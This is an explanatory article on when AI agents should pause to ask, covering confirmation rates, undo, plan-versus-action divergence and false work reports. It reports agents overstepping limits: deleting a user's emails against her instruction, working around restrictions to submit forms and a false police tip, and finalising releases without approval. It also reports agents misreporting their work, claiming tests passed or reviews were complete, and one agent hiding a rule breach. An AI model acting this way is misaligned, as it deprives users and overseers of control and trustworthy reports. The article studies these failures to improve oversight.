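Suppose a calendar entry saves the user $4 worth of time if they want it and takes $2 worth of time to remove if they don't, and a question takes 50 cents' worth of attention. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the entry, adding it without asking is worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) dollars, asking first is worth 4*p* − 0.5, and doing nothing is worth zero. The program should ask when *p* is between 12.5 and 75 percent, add the entry without asking when *p* is higher, and do nothing when it is lower.

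If the agent is handling the $3,900 business-class ticket to Madrid instead of the calendar entry, and the airline gives no refunds, a mistake costs $3,900. If the question still costs 50 cents, the agent should buy without asking only if the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 7,800.

This assumes that the user answers correctly. If the user catches only 13.6 percent of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, a question prevents less loss, and asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake is above about 1 in 1,060. The agent should still usually ask about an expensive purchase, even if the person approving it isn't very attentive. But Horvitz's rule includes only the cost of the present question. If needless questions make the user less careful with the next one, the true cost is higher than 50 cents.

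The rule's main weakness is that somebody has to estimate *p*. LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 e-mails that were or weren't about scheduling. An agent that has misunderstood an instruction may be very confident and wrong, like the one that thought the user had settled on business class. When a mistake would be very expensive, the rule requires more certainty than anyone can realistically verify, so it is simpler to ask every time. (Whether agents follow such rules is another matter.)

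How disruptive a question is also depends on when the agent asks it. Horvitz found that people wanted LookOut to wait longer before offering help when they were reading longer e-mails, and he built that delay into the program. An agent could likewise hold its less urgent questions until its principal finishes a paragraph or returns from a meeting.

### Several agents and one person

Many people now run several agents at once, and a question from one can delay the others. Wang, Liu and Wang model a manager whose agents each lack one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. An agent can ask the manager, search old records for the answer, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

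An agent with other work to do often does better to ask early, because the manager can reply while the agent works. An agent with nothing else to do has more reason to search for the answer first. In one example, the chance that the manager has to answer under the best policy rises from 50 to 75 percent when the agent is given an extra piece of work. A low number of questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent is well designed. Wang, Liu and Wang also recommend letting agents keep searching after they ask and withdraw the question if they find the answer.

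When several agents are waiting, the value of each question depends on the others. Wang, Liu and Wang propose a policy that weighs each question's value against the delay it causes other agents. They tested it on batches of four purchasing tasks with real agents and a scripted manager. When the manager was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the agents asked 3.0 questions per batch instead of 4.0, and the saving per batch averaged 11 percent compared with a policy that ignored the competition for the manager's attention. The saving varied widely across only ten batches. The scripted manager also never tired or gave a wrong answer, so the results cover delay but not rubber-stamping.

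### Undo instead of asking

If an action is easy to reverse, the agent may not need to ask. Aza Raskin made this argument about software interfaces in 2007, in List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. He argued that people who close many documents learn to close the window and click "OK" as a single gesture, so the warning comes too late to make them think. He doubted that a more demanding warning would help. One online game made players type a character's name before deleting it, but in his view this made them focus on the typing rather than the decision. He preferred Gmail's approach of deleting a message immediately and offering to restore it.

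Platt goes further in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* and calls confirmation "completely ineffective". That is an exaggeration, since most people in the browser studies heeded warnings about harmful websites, which were rare and usually right. Raskin and Platt are more convincing about routine questions such as "Are you sure you want to quit?", which appears constantly and is nearly always unnecessary. Many of an agent's permission prompts are also routine.

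*GoEX* (2024) applies the idea to agents. The user judges the result of each action and can undo it, instead of approving the action beforehand. Limits on what the agent can access contain the damage. This works well for files and databases that the system fully controls but, according to the paper, less well for e-mail, where the agent can use only the functions the provider offers.

A sent message is the clearest case in which undo fails. The sender may be able to delete it, but can't make the recipient forget it. E-mail programs with an "undo" button for sending just hold the message for a few seconds before it goes out. Payments vary more, since a shop may refund a purchase for a small fee, but money sent to a fraudster may be gone for good. Even a full refund comes too late for someone who has already missed a rent payment.

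Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn these differences into a five-level scale, with a default rule for each level:

| Level | Example | Default |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a file | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Making a booking that the user can cancel for a known fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
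| Hard to recover | Changing someone's access to a system | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending private information to an outsider | Never act without explicit approval |

They classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible. These labels are uncertain because classifying the tools took a lot of judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with the help of an AI system, he agreed with only 75. He thought most of the other actions were harder to undo than their labels suggested.

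Their tests also show how an apparently simple undo can go wrong. In one, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed it. Restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs. When both changes were on the same line, it left the file as it was for a person to sort out. One of Raskin's readers had complained of the same problem in a shared text editor.

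Asking based on whether an action can be reversed doesn't always mean asking less. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs. The rules would have produced 1,904 requests, slightly more than the 1,895 from asking before every action that changes something. But in 29 runs where hidden instructions had led the agent to take an identifiable harmful action, the rules would have made the agent ask about that action every time, while the simpler policy would have done so in only 18. The rules covered the other 11 because they treat visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data.

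A third policy, asking only about the most severe actions, would have cut the requests to 1,087 but covered just 9 of the 29 attacks. So, at least with these rules, asking less often would have left more attacks uncovered. The records don't show whether a person would have refused any of the harmful actions when asked.

The case for undo is partly a case for building ways to reverse agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with long-term memory, found some way of reversing mistakes in only 27 of 435 works, and ways of reversing outside effects such as payments were rarer still. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that two users could agree to reverse a transaction if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other, but warns that this protection could make users watch their agents less carefully. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026)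 recommends judging an undo by its consequences, since reverting a local file doesn't retract a version that others have already downloaded. Actions that are harder to repair should get more review beforehand.

Undo also depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time. Raskin's user usually notices a wrong click within a second. An agent's principal may come back an hour later, when the agent has built ten more steps on the mistake. Reversing it then means finding the first bad step and redoing everything after it, which is the rework that checkpoints are meant to avoid.

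## Do agents stop and ask when they should?

Agents trained to ask before consequential actions usually do, but they sometimes skip the question, and the user gets no sign that they skipped it. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, its Operator agent asked in 92 to 94 percent of the cases where the company's rules called for it.

### Enforced and discretionary pauses

The software around the model enforces some pauses by holding a tool call until the user agrees. Other pauses are left to the model and happen only if it writes a question instead of a tool call. Many products have both. Claude Code's permission prompts are enforced, but it asks for clarification only "as needed", according to its entry in the AI Agent Index, a database hosted by MIT.

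Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined ask users to approve individual actions. Fourteen let users set rules, often by writing them in plain language in a file that the agent reads. Unlike a permission setting, a written rule such as "ask me before deleting anything" works only if the model follows it. Wang and colleagues call this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

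When an agent decides for itself whether to pause, a skipped question can go unnoticed because the session looks just like one in which no question was necessary. The action log shows that the agent deleted a folder, but a reviewer has to work out whether it should have asked first. With an enforced prompt, the software can record a user's approval of a bad command, and someone can find the mistake later. An agent left to decide is also least likely to ask when it is confidently wrong, as the booking agent was.

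Enforced pauses also have limits. Software can stop every payment, but it can't easily detect an ambiguous instruction, so it doesn't replace clarifying questions. It covers only the kinds of action its designers thought to include, and users can switch it off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Without permission prompts, the agent stopped partway only if it asked a question or the user interrupted it.

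### OpenAI's Operator

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 as an early version of an agent that uses a web browser. The company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes four safeguards, and only one of them clearly relied on software to make the agent pause:

| Safeguard | When it applied | What stopped the agent |
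|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Entering passwords or payment details | The model asked the user to take over |
| Confirmation | Before placing an order or sending an email | The model asked for approval |
| Watch mode | On sensitive sites, such as email | Software paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page |
| Refusal | Banking transactions and decisions such as whom to hire | The model declined |

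Watch mode ensured only that the user was there. Someone could keep the page open and active without following what the agent was doing.

OpenAI's standing instructions for Operator specified when it should ask users for confirmation. The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy, and Willison (2025) noted that it "asks users for confirmation a lot". According to the text baoyu reposted in *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, Operator had to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message. It was not to ask about intermediate steps, such as putting an item in a shopping cart.

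OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the release, reports that without these safeguards the model made 13 mistakes on 100 requests like those OpenAI expected from users. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

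OpenAI then tested the finished agent on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the agent asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases that required it. If every task counts equally, it failed to ask in about 49 of them. It also refused 94 percent of the tasks it was supposed to decline.

In May 2025 the company moved Operator to a newer model, o3. OpenAI (2025) reports that this version asked 94 percent of the time on the same test, and every time for financial transactions. The rise from 92 to 94 percent could be chance. The perfect score for payments is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how many payments were in the test. If the 20 categories were equally large and payments made up one of them, the test included about 30 payments. An agent that failed to ask before one payment in ten would still have about a 4 percent chance of a perfect score on 30.

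At a miss rate of 6 percent, an agent that takes one consequential action every working day would take about 15 a year without first asking the required question.

### What a confirmation rate leaves out

These percentages measure how often the agent asks when it should, but not how often it asks needlessly, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100 percent. OpenAI did publish the corresponding figure for refusals. In one test, the first Operator wrongly refused 30 percent of the harmless requests, and the o3 version refused 13 percent. A similar figure for needless confirmations would show whether the agent had become better at judging when to ask or was just asking more often.

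OpenAI also decided which tasks in the test needed a confirmation, so the score measures how well the model follows the company's policy. A user who doesn't mind an agent moving calendar entries, or who wants to be asked about every item in the cart, would choose different tasks.

OpenAI claims in the system card that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by approximately 90 percent, but gives no calculation. If the agent asks 92 percent of the time, users would have to catch about 98 percent of the mistakes they are shown to achieve that reduction. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, and at that rate the reduction would be about 13 percent. At the 60 percent catch rate from Yan's experiment, it would be about 55 percent. Users may do better with Operator's mistakes, because a wrong recipient is easier to recognise than a dangerous command, but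 a 98 percent catch rate would be higher than air traffic controllers achieve with read-backs.

Both Operator figures date from 2025 and describe models that OpenAI has since replaced, so they aren't a guide to current agents. Some newer tests measure the damage an agent does instead of how often it asks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model a destructive behaviour rate of 18 to 25 percent in Claude Code tests that began with part of the session already written, compared with 40 to 48 percent for the older Opus 4.6. These tests were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so ordinary use should produce much less of it. An agent can also avoid destruction without asking, by refusing or finding a harmless way to do the job, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that it asks more.

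### Training an agent to ask

The most direct way to teach a model to ask is to show it examples. OpenAI trained the o3 version of Operator on data that marked where it should confirm, refuse or carry on. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks.

Developers also train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader rewards the good attempts. Rewarding only finished tasks can discourage asking. Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a correct booking and 0 for anything else, and the agent can't tell whether the user wants business class or coach. If nobody in the training environment can answer a question, asking scores 0 because the booking never happens. Guessing scores half a point on average, so over many such tasks the model learns to guess.

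Developers can correct this with a simulated user, a second model that is given the full request and told to hold back one detail, such as the cabin class, unless the agent asks. A question can then lead to a correct booking. If the agent succeeds 95 percent of the time once it has the answer, it averages 0.95 points by asking and still averages 0.5 by guessing.

But then the agent has a reason to ask whenever it is less than 95 percent sure, which could be very often. Developers can discourage this by charging for each question:

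| Charge per question | The agent should ask when its chance of guessing right is below |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 0.1 points | 85% |
| 0.5 points | 45% |

At the highest charge, an agent that is evenly split between business and coach would guess.

The grader should also distinguish a wrong action from an unfinished one. Suppose a correct booking earns 1 point, a question loses 0.1, and asking makes the agent 95 percent sure of the cabin class instead of 90. If a wrong booking earns 0, guessing is worth 0.9 points on average and asking is worth 0.85, so the agent guesses. If a wrong booking loses 5 points, guessing is worth 0.4 and asking is worth 0.6, so it asks. Horvitz compared acting and asking in the same way, but LookOut did the calculation for each email, while here the model learns it in training.

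Rewards like these suit clarifying questions better than confirmations, because the answer to "business or coach?" changes what the agent does, while the answer to "shall I place the order?" is usually yes. Suppose a correct order earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, the agent gets 2 percent of its orders wrong, and the simulated user catches every error. Confirming each order then gains 0.02 points on average but loses 0.1 points for asking, so training would gradually remove the confirmations as the agent became more accurate. That may be fine when the agent is buying shoes, but for actions nobody can reverse, developers need either a large penalty for mistakes or a fixed rule that the agent must always ask. The examples OpenAI used are closer to a fixed rule.

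Asking can make a large difference when instructions are incomplete. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which, in the best of the conditions tested, agents that could ask for missing details succeeded at 74 percent more tasks than agents that could not. This shows the value of the answers more than the agents' skill in knowing when to ask. A simulated user is also easier to deal with than a person, because it replies at once, has a clear goal and never tires of questions. An agent trained with one may therefore ask too many questions of someone who is in a meeting.

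### How often agents pause on their own

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy has the best data on how often agents ask for clarification outside tests. Across 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more than twice as often as users interrupted, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, reposted by CFA UK, an association for investment professionals.

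Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for a sample of these stops. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one stop in nine was a confirmation in the strict sense. Claude Code's enforced prompts may explain this, since the agent has less reason to ask about a command when the software will prompt the user anyway.

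The increase with difficulty suggests that the agent's questions are related to its uncertainty, but it doesn't show that they come at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that some questions may be unnecessary and that features such as plan mode may affect the count. Complex tasks also offer more occasions to ask, so even an agent that asked at random would ask more often on them.

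User interruptions give a rough idea of how often the agent failed to ask when it should have. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted in 5 percent of turns (a turn is the agent's work from the user's message until it stops), and experienced users in around 9 percent. In 32 percent of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which comes to 2 or 3 percent of all turns. In some of these the agent could have asked first, but in others it had probably made an ordinary mistake. The estimate also leaves out cases where the user wasn't watching or didn't notice the problem.

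More experienced users used automatic approval more often and also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work, which is plausible for programmers because they can test the result. It also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would call for more interruptions anyway.

The same study suggests that software could enforce the most important pauses without asking very often. Claude judged only 0.8 percent of nearly a million tool calls, taken from many companies' products, to be irreversible. If that is right, a compulsory pause before each irreversible call would interrupt about one call in 125. Claude may have counted too few calls as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi labelled more than half of the tools that change something as irreversible, although agents may seldom use those tools.

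### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to look through her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she says she asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails without asking. She sent three messages from her phone in about two minutes telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer.

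Accounts differ on how many emails Yue lost. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident entry with AI-generated text, puts the number in the hundreds. "Entire" is probably an exaggeration, since a command in her screenshot was meant to spare recent emails and those on a keep list.

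Yue's explanation was that her instruction had dropped out of the agent's context. At each step, a language model works from a single text, its context, which contains its instructions, the conversation and whatever the tools have returned. The context has a maximum length, and when it is nearly full, the software may replace the older part with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out "don't action until I tell you to", the model continues from a text that describes the clean-up job without that condition.

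Suppose the context holds 200,000 words and each email is 400 words long. A test inbox of 50 emails uses a tenth of the space, so the instruction stays in place however many times the user repeats the test. A real inbox fills the context after 500 emails. Yue had tried the agent on a small inbox for weeks without trouble, and she called trusting it with the large one a "rookie mistake". Her test was reasonable, but it could not have revealed a fault that appears only when the context is full.

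The cause isn't certain. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages. The software may have held them until the agent finished what it was doing, so the model would not have read them in time.

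*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents. Yue's case shows why the separation is useful. She was watching and objected, but she could not stop the agent from her phone.

Developers can make compaction safer by adding standing instructions back into the context at every step, though the model could still fail to follow them. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so an agent with permission to read her email but not to delete it could have done the whole job. That agent could not have deleted her email even if the summary had left out her instruction.

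### Working around a restriction

Yue's agent apparently lost the instruction to wait. In other cases, an agent meets an obstacle and looks for a way past it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Its main finding, quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), is that most of these cases were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

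In one case, the model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. In another, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site's records list the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October.

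A model whose training rewarded finishing tasks and not stopping would be likely to persist, but the cases don't establish that this was the cause. A simulated user might not have helped with the police form either. An automated test may have nobody to answer a question, so the model also has to learn that it can leave a task unfinished.

Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so it is hard to say how common they are. For Mythos Preview, however, the summary of the system card reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of its outputs. That could still mean up to 100 cases per million outputs, plus any that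 the monitoring missed.

Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring software reliably catches the behaviour.

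## Do agents do what they say they will do?

Agents often depart from their stated plans, and their reports don't always mention it. In a large collection of coding sessions, agents dropped about a quarter of the steps they had planned. Researchers checked 435 reports from the same collection by hand and found that 37 percent contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. Many changes of plan are sensible, so these figures don't show how often agents do something their principals would object to. But a principal can't assume that an agent will follow an approved plan or that its report is accurate.

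An agent's read-back, plan and report are all generated text. The same model also writes the tool calls, but nothing forces the two to agree. Checking an agent's faithfulness therefore means asking three separate questions:

| Question | How to check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plan predict the actions? | Compare the plan with the action log | The agent says it will book coach, then books business class |
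| Is the stated reason the real one? | Change the supposed reason and see whether the choice changes | The agent says it chose a flight for its price, but would have taken whichever flight came first in the list |
| Does the final report match the actions? | Compare the report with the action log | The agent says it added the trip to the calendar, but never opened the calendar |

An agent's plan, its report and its stated reasons can differ in accuracy. If an agent abandons its plan and says so, the plan was a poor prediction but the report is accurate. Reasons are the hardest to check, because an action log records what an agent did but not why.

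### Why a correct read-back means less from a model

When a nurse repeats "15 milligrams", the doctor learns that the nurse heard the right number. The nurse may still make a mistake later, but will usually prepare the dose they just repeated.

An agent can't mishear typed instructions, but it can copy one word for word and then write a tool call that violates it. A read-back in the agent's own words is more informative than a copy because it can expose a misunderstanding, such as the wrong cabin class. But it doesn't show that the agent will do what it has correctly described.

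Suppose that 10 of every 100 instructions would go wrong without a read-back. If the nurse misheard eight of those and would mishandle the other two despite hearing them correctly, read-back exposes the eight, and only 2 of the 92 instructions that the nurse repeats correctly go wrong. If an agent misunderstood two and would fail to follow the other eight despite understanding them, read-back exposes only the two, and 8 of the 98 instructions that the agent repeats correctly still go wrong.

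These proportions are invented, but agents do often fail to follow instructions they have received. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 36.5 percent of these episodes, the agent had failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received. For example, some agents marked tasks as done without the developer's approval, even after repeated objections. Ambiguous or incomplete instructions, which a read-back is more likely to expose, were a cause in only 15.4 percent.

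The exact shares are uncertain because the model's labels for causes matched those of human experts only 72 percent of the time, and "failed to follow a clear instruction" was partly a leftover category for cases that no other cause explained. In 90.5 percent of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, but most of those involved agents that exceeded their explicit authority, for instance by finalising a software release without confirmation.

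A model can write out a rule and then break it. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a demonstration agent, taken from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its reasoning, the model identified the rule that applied and recognized that it could comply by refusing. It then broke the rule and hid this from the user. It would presumably have read the rule back correctly if asked. This single case doesn't show how often such things happen.

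Repeating an instruction may make an agent more likely to follow it, because the repetition becomes part of the text the model works from. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs by coding agents and found that periodic reminders of a plan could reduce violations of it. However, the researchers' software gave those reminders repeatedly during the work, while an agent usually gives a read-back only once, at the start.

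### Plans compared with action logs

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what agents planned, did and reported in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. They sorted every planned step, tool call and reported action into six types, such as reading a file, writing to one, running a command and fetching something from the internet. This let them compare ordinary sentences with computer commands. They then calculated how far each session departed from its plan:

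divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|,

where *P* is the sequence of planned steps, *L* is the sequence of actions in the log and |*P*| is the number of planned steps. LCS stands for the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, ignoring anything in between.

Suppose an agent plans to fetch the documentation, read the program, edit it and run the tests. Here is the divergence for three possible logs:

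| Action log | Planned steps found in order | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch, read, edit, test | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Fetch, read, test, edit | 3 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Read, edit, read, edit | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |

In the second log, the agent did everything it had planned, but it ran the tests before the edit, so they didn't cover the new code. In the third, it abandoned two of the four steps.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a plan with a log in 2,646 sessions. The average divergence between the two was 0.36, and agents abandoned 27.7 percent of their planned steps on average.

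That figure is rough and could be wrong in either direction. It may understate divergence, because a typical plan had 6 steps and a typical log had 59 actions. A log that long will contain many of the planned types of action by chance. The measure also ignores details within a type. An agent that planned to edit one file and edited another would have a divergence of zero, as would one that planned to buy a coach ticket and bought business class. On the other hand, a language model extracted the planned steps from the agents' writing, and a check by hand found that 33 of 171 steps weren't in the text. The figure may therefore overstate divergence by counting agents as abandoning steps they never proposed.

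Divergence seems to have had little effect on whether the work needed fixing. Developers were as likely to change or remove an agent's code after a session with low divergence as after one with high divergence (odds ratio 1.00, 95 percent confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). The interval rules out a large effect in either direction.

This suggests that most departures were harmless, but it doesn't show that a principal can ignore them. Developers edit code for many reasons, and they fix only the problems they notice. A harmful departure, such as deleting the wrong folder, may also leave no faulty code behind.

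### When a changed plan is not deceptive

An agent usually writes its plan before it knows much about the problem. It may plan to fix a login fault in one file, then read the file and discover that the fault is in another, so sticking to the plan would be a mistake. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect their results to Lucy Suchman's argument, made in the 1980s, that people use plans as resources and don't follow them exactly.

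Hirzel and Jabbarvand's results also show the danger of following a plan too closely. Giving agents a standard plan helped them fix more software faults, but a poor plan was worse than none. People supplied the plans in this study, but an agent would presumably also do better to abandon a poor plan it wrote itself.

A changed plan is deceptive only if the agent misleads the principal, either by announcing steps it does not intend to take or by concealing the change afterwards. *AgentDecept* (2026) includes an example of concealment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to make additions and removals in a Spotify account. It made the additions but gave up on the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task as complete and reported only the additions. There might have been a good reason to stop, but the user needed to know that the removals were unfinished.

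Reporting a change doesn't always excuse it. If a user approves a plan because it leaves the customer database alone, and the agent edits the database and says so afterwards, the agent has still done something the user didn't agree to. Editing a different file than planned isn't the same kind of breach if the user cared only about fixing the login. A divergence score can't separate these cases, because it doesn't include what the user cared about when approving the plan.

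### Reports compared with action logs

The reports in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study referred to an average of 9.4 percent of the agent's actions. The typical report made four claims about a session of 59 actions. Some omission is reasonable because people don't want to read about every file the agent opened, but a short report can still leave out the action that mattered. About 0.3 percent of the tool calls looked irreversible, such as commands that delete a folder and its contents, and the study doesn't give the share of those that appeared in reports.

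Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports resemble the plan more than what happened. They calculated the share of a report's claims that fitted the plan, in order, and subtracted the share that fitted the log, so a positive score means that the report is closer to the plan. In the third log in the example, the agent read and edited the program but never ran the tests. If it reports "I updated the program and ran the tests", both claims fit the plan but only one fits the log, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

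The median score across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports weren't generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55), and in the sessions where they departed most, reports typically resembled the abandoned plan more than the log.

Part of this correlation comes from how the measures are defined. If the log contains the whole plan in order, anything in the report that fits the plan must also fit the log, so the score can't be positive. The positive scores at high divergence are better evidence, because the formula doesn't guarantee them. They still don't show that the agent meant to mislead, since it may have summarised the job by its goals, which the plan also lists.

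The study can't show how many of the claims were false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model's verdicts matched the hand check in only 56 percent of cases, when chance would have produced about 45 percent agreement. The model classified 66 of the claims as supported, while the hand check classified 36 that way. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts, and the resulting rate of false claims is too unreliable to quote.

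The hand check did find clear examples. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it searched test files but never ran a test. Another said it had created a pull request (a proposal to add code to a project), but the log contained no command that would create one.

### How many reports contain a false claim?

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports randomly sampled from SWE-chat, or 37.2 percent. Fifty-seven reports had three or more. One researcher compared the reports with the records of the work, and a second verified the results. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, so some of these claims may happen to be true.

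Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents, when challenged by a user, had admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3 percent of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. The overstated claims often described real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". A reader who asked for evidence of the tests would have found it, but would not have learned that the work was in the wrong place.

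After a challenge, sorting out one of these false claims typically took three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time. These figures exclude false claims that nobody challenged, which may have worse consequences.

In Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the researchers set the tasks themselves and so knew exactly what the agents should have done. They asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and planted defects for them to find. The files fitted within each model's context, and nothing in the tasks was impossible. An agent got credit for a file if it saw a single line unique to that file. The table covers all 1,140 runs:

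| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

When agents skipped files, their reports were misleading 80.4 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for a version of GPT-5.6. The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their users would have known to look further.

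These rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues chose large, tedious sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates also depend on a language model's judgment of whether each report had claimed a complete review. But nobody pressured the agents to lie, and a busy developer might easily make such a request.

Smyth and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test it, that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a job. If a grader reads a convincing report and can't tell that the agent skipped half the files, the agent scores better by claiming a complete review than by admitting to a partial one. OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model, and tried to correct them by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and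 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews in the experiment were misleading.

Developers notice some false reports. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, an agent misreported its own work in 22.6 percent of the episodes, usually by claiming success too early. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so false reports may not have become more frequent. The count leaves out any false report that the developer believed. Of the user accounts of failures studied in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3 percent described an agent that had misrepresented its actions.

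The studies overlap, since SWE-chat supplied all the sessions for two of them and 28 percent of the sessions in Tang and colleagues' study. They also concern coding, where a user can run the program and see whether it works. *AgentDecept* describes a case outside coding in which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its Gmail request limit, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible conversation. A user who didn't open the mailbox would have had no reason to doubt the report.

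False reports can also spoil later confirmations. For example, an agent that has run no tests might write, "All tests pass. Shall I release the new version?" The agent asks at the right moment and will do exactly what it proposes, but the user might have refused if they had known the tests were never run. Zhou and colleagues observed that descriptions of single steps can be wrong too. Software can avoid relying on the agent's description by building the confirmation prompt from the log.

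### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, may not show how the model reached its decision, even though it reads as if it does. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes two early studies from 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that the written reasoning was sometimes a justification for an answer the model had already reached. Lanham and colleagues tested whether answers changed when they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it.

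Researchers now often test faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

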